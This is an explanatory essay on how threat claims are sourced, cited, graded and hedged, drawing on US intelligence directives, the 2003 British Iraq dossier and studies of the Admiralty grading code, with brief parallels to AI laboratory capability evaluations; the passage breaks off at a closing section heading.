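# Provenance and sourcing standards for threat intelligence in government and AI laboratory risk assessments

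## How a threat report becomes a policy decision

Threat intelligence is information about who or what could cause harm, which governments and companies gather and assess to guide their actions. Its basic unit is the threat claim, a statement that some actor or system can cause a specified harm or intends to. Examples are "That country is building a nuclear weapon" and "This AI model can break into a company's network without human help". Governments have gone to war over such claims, and AI developers now rely partly on them when deciding whether to release a model. The person making the decision has rarely seen the original evidence, which passes through a chain of people who collect, translate, summarise and judge it. Each of them can make it less reliable.

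Sourcing standards require the people in that chain to record where a claim came from, how far to trust the source, and how sure they are of their conclusions. American intelligence agencies have published an unusually detailed set, which they adopted after a very public failure.

### One claim, from source to decision

In a hypothetical case, a dockworker in a port city tells a foreign intelligence officer that a militant group is making nerve agent in a warehouse. He carried blue drums into the building himself, but a guard told him what they were for, so the claim about nerve agent is hearsay. He may also have made up the whole story to get money or a visa.

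The officer is the collector, and she writes a raw report, which is a record of what one source said or one sensor recorded, before analysts have weighed it. Her interpreter may mistranslate "solvent" as "poison". She may leave out that the dockworker asked for payment before he talked, or include the guard's remark as part of the dockworker's own account, so that no later reader can tell it was hearsay.

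The dockworker saw the drums in March, and her service sends the report out in June. An analyst who opens the file in October may mistake the cover date for the date of the sighting. Meanwhile, an allied service receives a copy, rewrites it and sends it back under its own reference number. The dockworker also sells his story to a local newspaper.

The analyst now has three documents that agree. If he counts them as three confirmations, he has been misled by circular reporting, in which one claim returns by several routes. Something close to this happened in the President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles that the American president receives each morning. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission that examined the intelligence behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq, found in its *Case Study* (2005) that a steady run of articles on one topic looked like accumulating evidence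 even when every article went back to the same source.

The analyst's expectations also affect how he reads the evidence. Perhaps the group tried to buy chemicals five years ago, and he already half believes that it wants nerve agent. When its leaders claim that the drums hold paint thinner, he dismisses this as a cover story. The WMD Commission described much the same pattern among analysts before the Iraq war. They began with a reasonable hypothesis, that Iraq still had hidden weapons, and gradually became so sure of it that they read contrary evidence as proof of concealment.

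He then writes an assessment, a judgment that analysts draw from raw reports and other evidence for a decision-maker. He concludes that the group is "probably producing nerve agent." A month later, a colleague writing about port security starts from "the group's nerve agent programme" and estimates how many shells it could fill. Because she has dropped the "probably", her estimate looks firmer than the judgment it is based on. The US Senate's intelligence committee called this layering and found it in a few significant places in the pre-war work on Iraq, according to its press release, reprinted by the Acronym Institute in *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004).

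A briefer has one page and a few minutes to present the assessment to the minister. Briefers who shorten an assessment cut the doubts first. The WMD Commission concluded that the brevity of the president's morning articles left little room for nuance and that their headlines left none. The minister then tells parliament, "We know that this group is making nerve agent." Her officials have removed the description of the source to protect him, so her listeners don't see the reasons for caution. If the collecting service has since caught the source in a lie, the claim will stay in circulation unless somebody sends a recall, a notice that withdraws the report from everyone who received it.

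The minister then decides whether to order a raid. American intelligence agencies stay out of this last step. They make no policy recommendations, according to *Objectivity*, by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. Policymakers may also reject the agencies' judgments. A former senior intelligence officer, writing in *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* (The Contrarian), considers that friction normal and no discredit to the analysis. But a minister who sees only the verdict has no good reason to accept or reject it, because she cannot tell whether it rests on ten sources or on one dockworker.

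### Some distinctions

A raw report and an assessment can be wrong independently of each other. An officer may accurately record a source's lie, and an analyst may reach a wrong conclusion by combining true reports badly. A reader who selects individual raw reports takes on the analyst's work without the rest of the evidence.

That practice is currently disputed in Washington. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analytic manager who also briefed a vice president, published *What They Want to Hear* in July 2026. She writes that the White House had that month declassified selected raw reporting to back claims of election interference that the agencies' own finished analysis would not support. Curlee is a critic of the administration, and her article alone cannot settle what the full body of reporting showed. But the label matters because a member of the public who reads a declassified raw report sees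 an official document and may well take it for the agencies' conclusion.

People also use "threat", "vulnerability" and "risk" as if they were one thing. Definitions differ between fields, but a common division runs as follows. A threat is an actor or system that can or intends to do harm. A vulnerability is a weakness through which the harm could come, such as a port hospital with no antidote in stock. Risk puts the two together with the size of the loss. In its simplest form:

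risk = (probability of an attempt) × (probability that an attempt succeeds) × (loss if it succeeds)

Suppose the analyst puts the chance of an attempted nerve agent attack this year at 10%, the chance of success at 20% and the deaths from a successful attack at 500. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.20 × 500 = 10 deaths. If the dockworker invented his story and the true chance of an attempt is 1%, the expected loss drops to 1 death. Antidotes in the hospital would reduce the deaths from a successful attack without changing the estimated chance of an attempt. An error in that estimate changes the expected loss by the same proportion, and even careful checking of the other two numbers will not reveal it.

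The same division applies to AI. A model's ability to find and exploit software flaws is a threat, while hospitals' widespread use of unpatched software is a vulnerability. The risk depends on both, as well as on who can use the model and what safeguards its developer has put around it, so a high score on a test of hacking skill does not establish the risk by itself.

### Who makes threat claims

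Intelligence agencies remain the best-known producers of threat reports. U.S. agencies prepare an annual assessment of worldwide threats, and the Director of National Intelligence testified on the 2026 edition before a House committee on March 19, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). Security teams at technology firms also watch for intrusions into their own and their customers' networks, and publish reports naming the groups they hold responsible. Political and military leaders can also buy analysis from a fast-growing number of commercial services. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the agencies' share of what decision-makers read is shrinking quickly as a result.

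AI developers joined the list when they began testing their own models for dangerous abilities and publishing the results. Government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, also test models. Both work mainly through capability evaluations, which test what a model can do under stated conditions.

An AI laboratory's risk assessment also follows a chain from source to decision. The model under test is the source, as the dockworker was. The engineers who set up the test and log the output act as collectors, the logs and scores are the raw reports, and the published safety document is the assessment. As in the dockworker's case, evidence can become outdated or be counted more than once. A score becomes outdated when the developer updates the model, and three news articles about one test are still only one piece of evidence. Unlike a sighting in March, which no officer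 can repeat, the test can be repeated by anyone with access to the same model and set-up. One company also often builds the model, tests it, writes the assessment and decides whether to release it, which has no close parallel in the dockworker's case.

### Where the American standards came from

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. Such an estimate is meant to be their most authoritative joint assessment of a subject (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could build a device by the end of the decade. They also judged that it had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them, that it had resumed production of chemical weapons and probably held up to 500 metric tons, and that it was developing drones probably meant to deliver biological agents.

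The WMD Commission found all of these judgments wrong. After the invasion, American investigators found no revived nuclear programme, no mobile biological plants and no substantial chemical stockpile. The agencies were right about almost nothing except that Iraq's missiles exceeded the range the United Nations allowed. The commission blamed the agencies for collecting too little intelligence and for poorly checking their sources, who included a fabricator code-named Curveball. It also blamed analysts for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. The Senate committee had already concluded that most of the estimate's key judgments either overstated the raw reporting or had no support in it.

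The same agencies had made the opposite mistake twelve years earlier. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered a programme far larger than they had thought. The WMD Commission traced some of the later overconfidence to that shock. Rules that only made analysts more sceptical of alarming claims would have helped in 2002 but made the 1990 judgement worse. Better records of the evidence, and of how much was missing, would have been useful in both years.

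Congress responded with the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Its provision *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, now in the U.S. Code, requires the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. That person may not help produce any particular assessment and must regularly review assessments on chosen topics.

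Thomas Fingar, who led the reform of analysis from 2005 to 2008, recalls in *From Mandate to Results* (2024) that the agencies did not want or like the law. Congress had set goals without a plan for reaching them, and many analysts thought it was punishing everyone for the failures of a few. In Fingar's account, most of the required practices repackaged methods that analysts across the agencies already used. If he is right, the 2002 estimate failed because agencies did not reliably apply the methods they already had for handling sources. The more novel parts of the reform were joint training for new analysts, common criteria, and regular evaluation of every agency's work. But Fingar's office merged the evaluation results into a single report for Congress and showed each agency's weaknesses only to that agency, which avoided embarrassment but also kept Congress from comparing the agencies.

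The written rules followed in 2007. Directive 203, on analytic standards, dates from June 21, according to *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Directive 206, on how analysts must cite their sources, came later that year. The Director revised both in January 2015, according to FAS's catalogue, *Intelligence Community Directives*, and both were still on ODNI's own list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, in April 2026. In December 2022 Congress required every agency to train its analysts in Directive 203 annually, a requirement that lapses after five years.

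### What Directive 203 requires

The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains five analytic standards. Analysis must be:

- objective, which includes awareness of one's own assumptions and attention to contrary information;
- independent of political consideration;
- timely enough for its readers to act on;
- based on all available sources of intelligence;
- in keeping with nine further "tradecraft" standards, which set out the working methods.

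Under the nine standards, analysts describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and weigh alternative explanations. They address what matters to the reader, argue clearly, and explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. They aim for accuracy without avoiding hard questions for fear of being wrong. They use charts or maps where these help.

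The first four of these closely follow the points that Congress listed in 2004 for reviewers to check, and they are the most directly relevant to sourcing. Directive 203 has two notable gaps, however. It calls for a description of each source but contains no explicit test of whether two sources are independent. It also calls for analysts to explain a changed judgment but sets no procedure for recalling a report that turns out to be false.

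Its influence reaches beyond the agencies. At a conference in February 2020, specialists compared how companies, universities and America's closest intelligence allies apply such standards (*Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference*, 2020). But The Cipher Brief's article argues that the agencies designed their standards for a world of scarce secrets and long written reports, and that compliance can become a bureaucratic performance. That is a reasonable concern about any checklist, because an analyst can attach an impeccable source description to the dockworker's story without anyone having asked whether he was at work in March.

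### Sound sourcing and true conclusions

Before a policy decision relies on a threat claim, the claim should have provenance, meaning a traceable history from its origin through everyone who passed it on or altered it. Its source should be graded, and other sources that do not share the first one's errors should support it. The people who assess the claim must be free of pressure to reach a particular answer. The claim also needs a date after which someone must check it again.

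Careful sourcing does not guarantee a correct assessment. In its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted that a meticulous analyst can be completely wrong and a careless one completely right. Its staff therefore tried to finish reviewing the pre-war material before considering what investigators had found in Iraq after the war, so that they could judge the analysts' reasoning on what could have been known at the time.

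Suppose a minister orders a raid on a warehouse because a dockworker reported nerve agent there. The dockworker made the story up, but the raid happens to find nerve agent. The minister was right even though the sourcing was worthless. The dockworker's handlers will now believe him next time, and officials may also act on his other claims, such as the quantity of agent or the date of the planned attack, which are no more reliable than before. The paperwork could only help the minister before the decision, and at that point it would have looked the same if the dockworker had guessed wrong.

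The WMD Commission did not blame the agencies for suspecting that Iraq had kept its weapons, and it doubted that even a source among Saddam Hussein's closest advisers would have settled the matter. But it said the agencies could have been less wrong and should have been franker about what they did not know.

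## Recording where each claim came from

Provenance is easy to record on the day a source makes a claim, but hard to reconstruct later. The officer who met the dockworker knows when the dockworker saw the drums and whether he asked for money. By the time a minister reads the claim about nerve agent, the officer may have moved to another post and her interpreter may have left the service.

American agencies deal with this through Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. It is meant to let readers judge the sources behind an assessment and, with the right clearance, find them.

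### What Directive 206 requires

The directive applies only to finished assessments that an agency sends outside itself, and only if agencies have nominated that type of product for a central list. It does not cover raw reports or politicians' speeches.

In those assessments, an analyst must add a numbered endnote wherever the text names a source directly ("according to...") or a specific judgment, estimate, alternative hypothesis or confidence level depends on a source. For example, "The group is probably producing nerve agent" needs an endnote. Further reading goes in a separate, optional list, which analysts must not use merely to show how widely they searched. This restriction seems sensible, because a long list of references makes an assessment look well supported.

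Each endnote contains:

- the agency, author or other originator of the information;
- an identifier precise enough to retrieve the document;
- the title, with volume and issue where these exist;
- the date of issue or posting;
- the page number, where there is one;
- the secrecy markings of the endnote, of the extracted information and of the whole document;
- a source descriptor, unless the main text already gives one.

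The endnote should cite the "most original source" that presents the information in a form "appropriate for use in analysis". In the dockworker's case the analyst holds the officer's report, an allied service's rewritten copy and a newspaper story. If he follows the rule and can trace the other two to the officer's report, he cites that report each time, and a reader sees one reference number where there might have been three. But he can only trace the allied copy if the ally discloses where it got the story. Because the source must also be fit for analysis, he will probably cite the officer's report and not her notes of the conversation. If the interpreter mistranslated "solvent" as "poison", the endnote will lead to a report containing that error.

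A source descriptor is a short note on what makes a source more or less credible. It can cover access, motive, expertise, possible bias or deception, and the age of the information. Analysts must supply one when such factors bear on a particular judgment, or when the information dates from a very different time than the document containing it. A descriptor for the dockworker might read, "The source is a port worker who entered the warehouse in March, learned of the contents from a guard, and asked for payment before talking."

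For secret reports, the analyst must take the descriptor from the report itself and flag and explain any substantial change. This makes it harder for a source to sound more impressive as a claim is repeated. But if the officer never wrote down the request for payment, the analyst cannot copy it into the descriptor.

Finally, a source summary statement describes the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole, which sources matter most to the key judgments, and which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. ODNI "strongly" encourages these statements but does not require them. This is unfortunate, because a busy minister will not compare twenty endnotes but could learn from a summary that most of them trace back to one man. The directive also doesn't define "meaningfully corroborative", so an analyst who hasn't noticed that the sources share an origin can in good faith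 write that they corroborate each other.

When an analyst cites a source that may disappear, such as a web post, phone call or chat session, the agency must keep a record of it for at least one year. For products with a stated period of validity, such as National Intelligence Estimates, the agency keeps the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. The assessment itself, with its endnotes, stays on file. Investigators who open an inquiry eighteen months after a warning with no stated period of validity could therefore find a correct endnote but no record of the conversation it cites.

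In a crisis, an agency may send out an assessment without full sourcing, but must reissue it with the sourcing as soon as feasible and within 30 days. This exception is reasonable because analysts can't be expected to format twenty endnotes during an attack. But if a minister orders a raid on the second day, endnotes that arrive on the thirtieth help only those who review her decision. She could at least ask for one spoken sentence about the source, which takes no longer to say than the briefing's headline.

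### Purchased data and AI tools

Directive 206 was a poor fit for material that analysts buy or generate. A supplementary standard, ICS 206-01, addresses this. ODNI signed it on 2 December 2024, and it replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. ODNI lists the new standard among its directives, under a notice that the agencies' policies are being reviewed for compliance with "Executive direction".

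The standard separates publicly available information, such as a newspaper article, from commercially available information, such as a database that a company sells. A Pangea Research guide that quotes the standard at length explains that this matters because a reader can look up the article herself but may have to buy access to the database. When the provider is not the original source, the citation should state who created or owns the data, where it is hosted, and any enrichments or changes made to it.

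Suppose a firm buys ships' radio position signals, fills the gaps with estimates and sells the resulting tracks. One track shows a freighter stopping at the dockworker's port. If the analyst cites only the firm, her reader can't tell whether a receiver picked up the ship's signal there or the stop was estimated by software.

ICS 206-01 also contains rules on citing AI tools, which the 2017 version did not mention. The rules cover programs that recognise objects in photographs as well as those that write text. A practitioner's checklist, *ICS 206–01*, lists what analysts should record: the tool's name and version, the origin of its training data, its measured performance and the relevant settings. An analyst who uses software to find missile launchers in satellite images would note its error rate and the confidence threshold for flagging an image. Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser, told GovCIO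 Media & Research in *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that analysts who take judgments or scores from an AI system need to be able to cite how the system arrived at them.

*Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019) had already applied Directive 206 to AI products. It also added a note, missing from the checklist, of which data had most influenced a given prediction.

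The rules seem weakest for generated text. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's post for the data vendor Babel Street, reproduces the standard's sample entry. The entry names a fictional platform and gives the prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing and its history with citations from National Geographic. This shows how the text was produced, but a reader can't use it to check any statement about Beijing, because the same prompt may produce a different answer next time and such systems sometimes invent references. The older rule about the most original source works better here. The analyst should find the magazine article, read it and cite that, and mention the AI tool only as the way she found it.

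### Provenance that software can read

Endnotes are written for human readers. Network security teams exchange more threat data than anyone could read, including lists of internet addresses that intruders have used, and their software may block an address seconds after it arrives. The data itself therefore has to include its provenance.

A common format is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which the standards body OASIS maintains. A STIX record is a small block of labelled fields, and in the current version, 2.1, several of them do the work of an endnote:

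- `created_by_ref` points to the person or organisation that created the record;
- `external_references` lists outside material, such as a published report on the intrusion;
- `confidence` holds a number from 0 to 100 for how sure the creator is that the data are correct.

Timestamps show when the creator made and last changed the record. Only the creator may issue a new version. Anyone else who wants to change the record must make a new one, which they can mark as derived from the original.

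All the fields listed above are optional, so a record with no named creator, references or confidence value is still valid STIX. `created_by_ref` identifies whoever made the record, who may never have seen the attack. If one company observes and records an intrusion and two others each write their own record of it, a defender receives three creators' names for a single observation. The references field reveals the common origin only if the other two companies filled it in.

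American intelligence agencies have their own format for finished assessments, a data specification that, according to ODNI, uses machine-readable labels to support requirements from Directives 203 and 206, among others. OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, has a project for an open-source intelligence standard meant to complement both Directive 206 and STIX.

### The British dossier of February 2003

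On 30 January 2003 the office of the British prime minister, Tony Blair, published a 19-page document called "Iraq: Its Infrastructure of Concealment, Deception and Intimidation". (A separate dossier of September 2002 dealt with Iraq's weapons.) According to its first sentence, the January document drew on "a number of sources, including intelligence material". On 5 February the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, praised it before the UN Security Council as a "fine paper".

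Most of the British government's 2003 dossier on Iraq came from published articles, without acknowledgement. Glen Rangwala, a Cambridge politics lecturer, compared the texts page by page. His *British Intelligence Iraq Dossier Relies* (2003) traced nearly everything on pages 6 to 16 to three authors. Ibrahim al-Marashi, a postgraduate student in California, had published a guide to Iraq's security services in the *Middle East Review of International Affairs* in September 2002. Ken Gause and Sean Boyne had written for *Jane's Intelligence Review* in 2002 and 1997 respectively. A last passage seemed to come from a 1998 paper by Anthony Cordesman. In New Lines Magazine's *From the Dodgy Dossier to the Cambridge Controversies* (2024), al-Marashi counts 19 paragraphs that the government took almost word for word from his work.

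The compilers also made changes, and the ones that Rangwala lists mostly made Iraq look worse:

| Original author | Original wording | Dossier |
|---|---|---|
| al-Marashi | "monitoring foreign embassies in Iraq" | "spying on foreign embassies in Iraq" |
| al-Marashi | "aiding opposition groups in hostile regimes" | "supporting terrorist organisations in hostile regimes" |
| Boyne | "recruited from regions loyal to Saddam" | "press ganged from regions known to be loyal to Saddam" |
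| Boyne | 18,000 to 40,000 members of the Fedayeen Saddam, a militia | 30,000 to 40,000 |

The second change is the most serious. Al-Marashi had not written that Iraq's main intelligence service supported terrorists, but anyone reading the dossier would have assumed the claim was a finding of British intelligence.

At one point the compilers mistakenly pasted Boyne's description of one Iraqi agency, General Security, into the section on another, Military Security. The dossier therefore dates Military Security's creation to 1992 but its headquarters move to 1990, and it names the wrong man as its head.

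Al-Marashi's material was also older than its publication date suggested. His thesis concerned the Iraqi agencies' activities in Kuwait from August 1990 to January 1991, and his main source was a collection of captured Iraqi documents, which The Wilson Quarterly's *The Dodgy Sex Dossier* puts at 300,000. Rangwala concluded that the information presented as current was twelve years old. That is probably too harsh on the article, since World Socialist Web Site (2003) reported that al-Marashi said he had followed the Iraqi services for the ten years since. But the government had promised "up to date details", according to the same report, and readers of the dossier could not tell which sentences came from 1991 and which from later years.

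The copying came to light because Rangwala, a Cambridge scholar, recognised the prose. On 4 February he emailed al-Marashi to ask whether al-Marashi had written the government's dossier. Al-Marashi, who had never heard of it, replied that he hadn't. According to Democracy Now!'s *Infrastructure of Concealment, Deception and Intimidation*, Rangwala also wrote to two Cambridge students, who passed his email to journalists. Channel 4 News broadcast the story on 6 February. The evidence was hard to dispute because the dossier repeated al-Marashi's stray comma after "Saddam appointed", and its spelling of "Ba'th", Saddam Hussein's party, changed from page to page depending on whose article the compilers were copying.

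A minister later told parliament that the Communications Information Centre had produced the dossier (Hansard, 2004). Blair had presented it to the House of Commons as "further intelligence". The Commons Foreign Affairs Committee found that nobody had told him where it came from, and that he had misrepresented its status and "inadvertently made a bad situation worse". Julian Lewis, an MP, read that passage to the House and added that al-Marashi had told the committee that his own article and the two from *Jane's* made up 90 percent of the dossier (Lewis, 2003, *Point of Order*).

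Rangwala also concluded that Britain had no independent sources on Iraq's internal politics. The copying doesn't prove this. A publicity unit may copy from the internet because the agencies have nothing, or because they won't release what they have. Copying also doesn't make a statement false. Much of al-Marashi's description may have been accurate, but the dossier's readers lost the chance to check it.

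### The citation that was missing

In the form that Directive 206 prescribes, an endnote to the passage on Iraq's main intelligence service could have read as follows:

> (Unclassified) Ibrahim al-Marashi, "Iraq's Security and Intelligence Network: A Guide and Analysis ..."

The last sentence goes beyond the elements listed in the directive. It is based on the 2024 standard, which requires a record of any changes to a provider's data. The requirement is worth having because an official who had to write that sentence would have restored the original wording instead.

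The endnote alone would have revealed the author but not the age of his evidence, because "September 2002" looks fresh in January 2003. The descriptor supplies the earlier date. A source summary statement could have covered the rest:

> Almost all of pages 6 to 16 comes from published work by al-Marashi (2002), Gause (2002) and Boyne (1997). Boyne puts the minimum size of the Fedayeen Saddam at 18,000, and Gause puts it at 10,000.

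Blair would have found it hard to call the document "further intelligence" if that had been on its first page. An official checking the figures would also have seen that neither author gave a minimum of 30,000.

Even today, the American rules would not have required these notes, because those rules bind intelligence agencies and a publicity unit compiled this dossier. If an agency had written it under Directive 206, someone would have removed the endnotes before publication.

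### Protecting sources from the public's questions

According to ODNI's text, when agencies intend an assessment for public release, sourcing information "will be removed prior to publication". Officials with clearance can trace a claim to its origin, but citizens and most legislators get the conclusion without the means to test it.

An intelligence service has serious reasons to keep even a description of a source secret. If the militant group read that someone who carried drums into its warehouse had talked, it could identify the source from a list of who worked that day, and might kill them. Other people would also stop talking to the service, which would make later assessments worse.

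This argument applies to the dockworker but not to al-Marashi, who had put his name on a public website. The American rule makes no exception for published material, so endnotes citing journal articles are removed along with those citing spies. One reason may be that if an agency printed only its open citations, a hostile government could look for judgments with no endnote and infer which ones relied on secret sources. An agency could make this harder by listing its published sources at the end of the document without tying them to particular sentences. Such a list would have quickly exposed the February dossier.

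ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (Directive 208) also requires versions of an assessment that are shortened or sanitized for a wider audience to match the secret version in their facts, judgments, confidence levels and wording about probability. This is a good rule, but only someone who can read both versions can tell whether an agency has followed it.

Rangwala, a lecturer in Cambridge, could check the dossier because its real sources were public. If the compilers had changed "opposition groups" to "terrorist organisations" in a secret informant's account, no outsider could have noticed. When sources are secret, readers therefore lose this outside check and have no other.

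Describing sources without naming them would restore part of it. Most of what a reader needs to know about the dockworker doesn't identify him: he is a single human source, he had the crucial fact second-hand, and his information was seven months old by October. If only two people entered the warehouse in March, even "a worker who saw the building" could identify him, and the agency can write "one human source with indirect knowledge" instead. The public would still learn that the claim rested on one person's hearsay. Directive 208 already tells officials to develop guidance on how to describe sourcing at different levels of secrecy.

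The public must take the agency's word for such descriptors. An agency can write "several independent sources" whether or not it has them, so someone outside the agency with clearance to see the files has to check.

Two committees with different access to secret material reviewed Britain's use of intelligence on Iraq in 2003. The Foreign Affairs Committee took evidence from al-Marashi and established how Blair came to misdescribe the February dossier without needing secret files. It had more trouble with the wider case for war, and an opposition motion recorded in Hansard cited members' complaints of too little time and "insufficient access to crucial documents". The Intelligence and Security Committee (2003), whose members were parliamentarians cleared to see secret material, reported on the intelligence itself that September. It also examined the February dossier, and the official summary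 of *Iraqi weapons of mass destruction intelligence and assessments* confirms that the dossier contained material the agencies had not assessed.

Cleared reviewers can check whether the "several independent sources" in a published descriptor exist, which readers can't tell from the descriptor alone. The public must then trust the reviewers, so it matters who appoints them and whether they may publish a disagreement. To be useful to a minister, reviewers also need to see the file before she orders the raid. Both committees reported months after the invasion, when their findings could correct the record but no longer affect the decision.

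## Grading sources and stating confidence

A reader with many reports and little time may not get through a descriptor for each one. Many services therefore compress their opinion of a report into a letter and a digit. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised this system, the Admiralty code, during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. The US Army's version appears in Samet's *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975):

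| Letter | Reliability of the source | Digit | Accuracy of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

NATO now calls the second scale "credibility", which is a better name because the digit expresses how probable the claim is given everything else known. The letter reflects roughly how often the source's earlier reports proved true. The Army's manual told officers to judge the two separately. A habitual liar whose story other sources confirm should get E1, and a trusted agent whose story contradicts everything else should get A5.

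The officer who met the dockworker had never used him as a source, so she grades his reliability F. The militant group once tried to buy chemicals, so she judges his claim about nerve agent possibly true and grades the report F3. If she then sees the newspaper story and doesn't know that he sold it to the paper, she may raise the grade to F1.

A B2 means that the source is usually right and that this claim is probably true. It doesn't show whether the source saw what he reported or knows the subject. A harbour pilot may have earned his B with reports on shipping and know nothing about chemistry. Samet suggested rating a source separately for each subject he reports on. The worst grade is E5. F6 means only that the officer had no basis for judging the source or the claim, but it is easy to misread as the worst grade because it is at the bottom of both scales. A stranger with a true warning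 of tomorrow's attack could well receive an F6.

### How officers use the grades

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace published a study of the grades officers gave to reports in a US Army field exercise. According to Samet's summary, fewer than half of the reports had both grades. Of those that did, 87% had matching grades (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were graded B2. Some matching is natural, since good sources tend to provide accurate reports. But when about three-quarters of these reports have the same grade, the grades hardly help a reader decide which ones to trust.

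Baker and Mace compared the grades that officers on an intelligence course gave with the answers their school considered correct. The officers' grades differed from the school's about one time in seven for the source and about half the time for the information. A flow chart of simple questions, meant to lead them to the right grade, didn't help.

Samet studied how 37 Army captains near the end of their intelligence training interpreted the grades. Of these, 21 had used the code before. In one task he gave them a report's letter and asked how likely each digit was, and in another he gave them the digit and asked how likely each letter was. They did the same tasks again two weeks later. Ten of the 37 treated the letter and digit as independent, as the manual required. The other 27 expected an A to come with a 1 and a C with a 3.

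He also asked them to imagine a report warning of an attack on their camp the next day, and to estimate the probability of the attack for each combination of grades. On average, they estimated 96% for a report graded A1, 81% for B2, 60% for C3 and 14% for E5. The digit affected their estimates much more than the letter. They estimated about 75% for a confirmed story from an unreliable source (E1), but only 38% for an improbable story from a completely reliable source (A5).

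The captains mostly agreed on the order of the grades but disagreed widely on what probability each one meant. When Samet showed them one scale at a time, the probabilities they gave for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 40% to 80%. One captain might therefore evacuate the camp on a report that another would consider slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

More than 80% of the captains thought that any problems came mainly from officers' inability to use the scales, but Samet blamed the scales themselves. When an officer knows nothing else about a claim, its source's record is the best available guide to whether it is true, so she has good reason to let the source's letter grade influence the digit she gives the claim. Samet proposed replacing both ratings with a single probability that the report is true.

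A single figure of 50% would make the grade clearer, but the minister's officials couldn't tell from it whether the doubt was about the dockworker or his story. If they doubt the dockworker, they should question him again or check his employment records, but if they doubt the story, they should look for other signs of nerve agent at the warehouse. It would be better to keep the two judgments separate and put a number on the second.

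More recent experiments only partly match Samet's results. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of grades to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with those grades would be, and how likely they were to use it. For most of these questions, the letter and the digit counted about equally. Like Samet's captains, the analysts rated an E1 as more likely to be accurate than an A5, but they showed no preference between an A3 and a C1. Both groups gave the letter more weight when rating trustworthiness. The public's answers closely resembled the analysts', so training may do little to change how people read the code, although more than a third of the analysts weren't familiar with the scales.

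Mandel and colleagues reported in 2023 that people judge less consistently when the letter and the digit conflict. Kelly and colleagues reanalysed those data with a different measure of error and did not find the pattern, which suggests that the original measure had produced it.

None of these experiments tested whether reports with good grades were true more often than reports with bad ones. Participants in the 2025 study saw only the reports' grades, not the reports themselves. When the experiments find that two readers interpret a B2 differently, they can't establish which reader is right.

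### Likelihood and confidence

The Admiralty code grades raw reports. An assessment combines many of these reports, and the analysts who write it have to tell the minister how probable their conclusion is (American analysts call this "likelihood") and how good the evidence behind it is ("confidence").

ODNI's Directive 203 sets standard terms for likelihood and gives each a percentage range. The British government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment issues a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick.

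| American terms | Range | British terms | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
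| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The American probability ranges meet, while the British ones have gaps between them so that analysts do not have to argue over whether a chance is 79% or 81%. The scales differ most just below the middle. An analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 42% must call it "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. A minister would probably react very differently to those two phrases.

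Directive 203 treats confidence separately from likelihood. Confidence may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analysts' understanding of the topic. The directive gives "high confidence" as an example of a level but doesn't define the levels. It also bans putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusing readers.

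"Likely, with low confidence" may sound like a contradiction, but it is coherent. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that the dockworker is honest. If he is, the analyst puts the chance of nerve agent in the warehouse at 90%, and if he isn't, at 10%. The overall chance is:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

On either scale, 66% is "likely". But confidence in that estimate should be low, because an afternoon spent checking the dockworker's employment records could change it to nearly 90% or nearly 10%.

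Suppose instead that laboratory samples prove that exactly two of the group's three warehouses contain nerve agent, but somebody has lost the labels. The chance for any one warehouse is 67%, almost the same as before, but confidence in that figure should be high. In the dockworker's case, the minister would gain a lot by waiting a day for the records, but here more office work on the same evidence won't change the odds, and she has to decide whether to open a warehouse.

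But some combinations of likelihood and confidence make no sense. An analyst who calls an attack "almost certain" is claiming to have ruled out nearly every way he could be wrong, and he can't do that with poor evidence. A National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI (2024) describes an "almost certain" judgment made with low confidence as "nonsensical", though Directive 203 doesn't forbid it.

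### Whether analysts comply, and whether it helps

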